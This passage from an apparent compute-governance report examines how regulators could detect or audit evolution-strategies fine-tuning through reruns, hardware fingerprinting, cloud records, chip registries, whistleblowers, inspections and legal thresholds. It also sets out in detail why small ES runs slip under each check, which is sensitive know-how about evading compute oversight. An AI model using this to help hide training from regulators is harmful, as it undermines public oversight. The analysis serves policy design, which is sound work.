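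A perturbed model would usually fail this test. Tiny rounding differences are enough to change a model's text, and an ES changes every parameter by far more. A score is weaker evidence than a text, because two slightly different models may solve the same number of problems. In one of Cho and Han's tests with 16 problems, mirrored pairs of perturbed models tied 19% of the time. If a perturbed model tied with the declared one as often, the scores from five reruns would all match by chance only about once in 4,000 attempts.

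The number of reruns needed depends on how much of the declared work is false. If a share p of the outputs came from undeclared models, the chance that n random reruns include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance takes 300 reruns if p is 1%, and 3,000 if p is 0.1%. If a machine spent half its time on an ES, five reruns would give a 97% chance.

As with reruns of ES trials, a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Cankaya writes that a false entry in the technical records or a fault in the equipment could also cause one. For exact reruns to be possible, operators would have to log details such as the software versions and how many requests each chip handled together.

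Rerunning also covers only the work that the operator declares. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed design for the recording device, which nobody has built yet. The device is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of a data centre. Most useful results are large, but they acknowledge that hidden computing with very small outputs would need other checks. They don't mention ES, but a worker that sends a few bytes per update fits that description closely.

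The most useful of those other checks is probably accounting. If the declared work explains only 60% of the computing a group of chips could have done, and the power meter shows that they were busy all day, the operator has to explain the rest. Cankaya also suggests requesting randomly chosen parts of the data that the operator says a machine holds, and timing the response to check that the machine didn't fetch them from elsewhere. An ES worker that had updated its model would fail this test unless it kept a second copy of the original weights, but nobody has yet shown that such timing can distinguish data in one server's memory from data in another's.

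All of these checks rely on guarded buildings, inspected cables and the operator's consent. They suit a few large data centres far better than 30 small sites that no inspector knows about.

### Proving what a declared run did

A developer who wants to show that a fine-tuning run followed the rules has a much easier task. Someone with the seed log can already rebuild the final model, and rerunning some of the trials would show whether the recorded rewards were genuine.

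*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a similar audit for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals its records with hashes before it learns which training steps the auditor will check. The auditor then restores a saved copy of the training state and repeats the steps leading up to each chosen step. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the audit caught both false reports and skipped updates. In separate tests, 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave bit-for-bit identical results.

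Xia and colleagues used LoRA and backpropagation, so the auditor needs saved copies of the adapter's weights, the optimizer's running averages and the random number generator's state. With a simple ES, the log would replace these copies. The auditor could work through the log once, pausing at randomly chosen trials to run the perturbed model on the training problems and compare the rewards with those in the log. In a run of 500 updates with 30 trials each, if 1% of the rewards were false, checking 300 of the 15,000 trials (2%) would give about a 95% chance of finding a false one.

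Xia and colleagues had mixed results from checking the most suspicious steps first. When the provider had changed the learning rate, concentrating on steps with unusual losses or unusually large updates cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests. But the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks when the provider had skipped updates, which seldom looked unusual.

The developer would have to show the auditor the training problems, which may be confidential, and both sides would need to use the same arithmetic or agree on a tolerance for differences in their results. The log can prove that the developer trained the declared model as described, but it can't rule out other training runs.

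### Cloud companies' records

Heim and Pilz suggest using cloud companies' records to catch a developer who splits a run, but this requires a way to tell which jobs belong together. Seferis and Fist (2026) propose one in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They compare splitting a run to dividing a bank deposit into small amounts to avoid a reporting rule. Their scheme assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that each checks its customers' identities, and that they share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.

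The first step checks each job against limits on total computation, computation per second and the speed of data exchange between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as possible training. The second step adds together a customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data.

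For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest limiting a single job to 10²⁴. The ES run on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model described earlier would need about 2.4 × 10²¹, roughly 400 times less. To make a frontier run take at least three years, the limit on computation per second would be about 10¹⁸ operations, the output of around 1,000 H100 chips. An ES worker that fits on a single server would stay below all three limits. A larger model spread over several servers might exceed the limit on data exchange, but it would then also exceed that limit when answering customers' questions.

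The second step would not connect the workers either, because they exchange so little data. Seferis and Fist say their method fails only when parallel jobs can train with almost no data exchange. They were thinking of separately trained parts of a mixture-of-experts model, and they considered this possibility unproven for frontier models. An ES meets the condition for fine-tuning but is far from meeting it for pre-training.

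The records would still show which chips each customer rented and for how long. A regulator could add up each customer's chip hours, whether or not the jobs exchanged data, and ask about unusually large totals. This would help catch a company using an ES on a very large scale, but would do little to catch a single fine-tuning run, which might use no more chip hours than a business running a model to answer its customers.

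### Chips, people and purchases

The remaining signs lie outside the machines. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could train large models at sites below every proposed reporting threshold, though at extra cost, and rates six ways of preventing this:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
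| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration of sites with large memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These are one researcher's judgements about pre-training, where a developer might need hundreds of sites. None of the four recommended measures depends on the training method, so using an ES would not directly weaken them. But they work less well against small operations such as fine-tuning.

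A registry records who owns each advanced chip and when it changes hands. A location check adds a timed exchange of messages between the chip and a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is less than 300 km away. If many chips stopped replying at once, the regulator would know something was wrong. Rahman notes that many existing chips lack the firmware for this and will stay in use for years. A registry also shows where a chip is, not what it is doing, so it would not distinguish an ES worker from a properly registered server.

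Whistleblower programmes are more likely to work when a training run involves many people. Hundreds of sites need staff to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them might report the run. An ES run on one group of 128 chips might involve only a handful of people. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting breaches of chip export rules, but not unauthorised training.

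The same difference affects purchase records. Auditors can find a company that buys thousands of chips through many small orders, much as banks look for split deposits. Auditors would have little reason to notice someone who rents 128 chips for four days or already owns them.

The memory rule would require owners to register any site with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman chose this figure to stop developers from training large models on chips with a lot of memory but modest computing power. The rule would cover few ES workers, since a site at the limit could hold even the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and have 470 GB left for working memory.

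Inspections may be more useful against ES training than against other scattered methods, if inspectors know where to look. Rahman points out that finding one training site can expose the others. From an ES worker, an inspector would get the current model, the addresses the worker communicates with and, if the log had been saved, the history of the whole run. As a precedent for regular inspections, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022.

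A network that accepts strangers as workers has to advertise, and anyone who joins receives the model, the seeds and the rewards. An inspector may therefore be able to join instead of visiting. Such a run would not be secret, though it might be hard to stop. Small groups who trust each other and already have the hardware are best able to hide ES fine-tuning.

### Which rules reach fine-tuning

Detection helps a regulator only if the training breaks a rule or should have been reported. *Beyond Training* observes that compute governance in practice covers training and not inference. Most compute governance thresholds are also far above the size of a typical fine-tuning run.

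The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 explain when someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the highest-risk class and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

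The training method makes no difference to this test. Under the Act's recitals, computation counts if it is used for any activity meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning, so the forward passes of an ES run should count. But they rarely involve enough computation to reach the threshold. Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a third of that is about 5,000 times the computation used in the ES run described above. Even the lowest substitute figure is about 14 times what that run used.

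California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Someone who downloaded the same Llama model and fine-tuned it with an ES would remain well below that threshold, even counting Meta's original computation. The strict international agreement that Rahman examines would monitor training that uses 10²² operations or more, and the example run would use only about a quarter of that.

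A developer could therefore do most ES fine-tuning openly without triggering any of these thresholds. The same is true of fine-tuning by backpropagation, which usually needs less computation for the same result. Seferis and Fist consider this a weakness of compute thresholds in general, because other researchers have shown that removing the safety training from an open model can be cheap. They worry mainly about future open models, which may be more dangerous than those available when they wrote.

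*Beyond Training* (2026) argues for rules on inference as well as training, because a developer can make a model more capable by letting it use more computation for each answer. Such rules could apply to an ES worker without proof that it was training, since it mostly runs a model. They would also apply to every company that runs a model for its customers.
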